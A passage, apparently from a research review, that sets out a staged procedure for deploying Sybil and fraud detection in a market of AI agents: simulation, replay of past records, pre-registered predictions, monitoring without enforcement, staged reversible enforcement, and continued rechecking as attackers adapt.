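These studies suggest a procedure for moving a mechanism from simulation into a live market.

The operator can usually measure several of the simulation's inputs: how many agents completed a job last month, how unevenly they share the work, how many ratings follow a payment, and what an identity and a rating cost. It may also know how many agents each owner has. It can estimate false alerts by running the mechanism on a test copy without attackers, as Nyberg and colleagues did. The attacker share is the hardest input to measure, so the simulation should cover values from well below 1% to a majority.

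The next step is to run the mechanism on records of real past activity before adding any attackers. If it flags 1% of the simulated honest agents but 6% of the agents in the records, either the records contain attackers or the simulated agents are too alike. Staff can inspect a sample of the flags to judge which is more likely. The operator can then add simulated attackers to the records, as in the tests of Anduin, although the agents in the records can't respond to them.

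The operator should write down the simulation's predictions for the live market before measuring it. For example, the simulation might predict that the mechanism will flag 1% to 2% of agents in the first month, with at least half of the flags correct, and catch 70% to 90% of planted Sybil groups within ten days. It also helps to record a simple competing forecast in advance, such as the rate in the replayed records, because the simulation should be more accurate than that to be worth running. If the predictions fail, the operator can correct the simulation, but must test the corrected version on new data.

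At this stage, the mechanism runs without enforcement, so it flags agents but nobody restricts them. Staff check random samples of flagged and unflagged agents, and use planted attackers to measure how often the mechanism detects known kinds of attack. Wrong flags do little harm as long as they stay private. The results are likely to be better than they will be once enforcement begins, because attackers who lose nothing by being flagged have no reason to change their behavior.

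**Enforcement should come in stages**, starting with reversible measures such as delaying payment to a flagged seller until someone has reviewed the case. The operator can apply these measures in randomly chosen job categories and compare fraud and lost honest business there with the other categories. Choosing individual sellers at random would work less well, since banning one member of a cartel also affects the others. In a network with several governing organisations, the members must agree beforehand who may restrict an agent and how its owner can appeal. In an open network, a buyer may only be able to refuse to deal with an agent.

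**Rechecking as attackers respond.** Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments on Moltbook before the platform intervened, and 0.5% afterwards. Whoever ran them may have given up, or moved to new accounts that the analysis did not link to the old ones. At Tuenti, a graph-based detector that had worked well in its first test did much worse in a later one. An operator should therefore keep inspecting random unflagged agents after enforcement begins, regularly plant attackers that behave in new ways, and then simulate the behaviour of any that get through.
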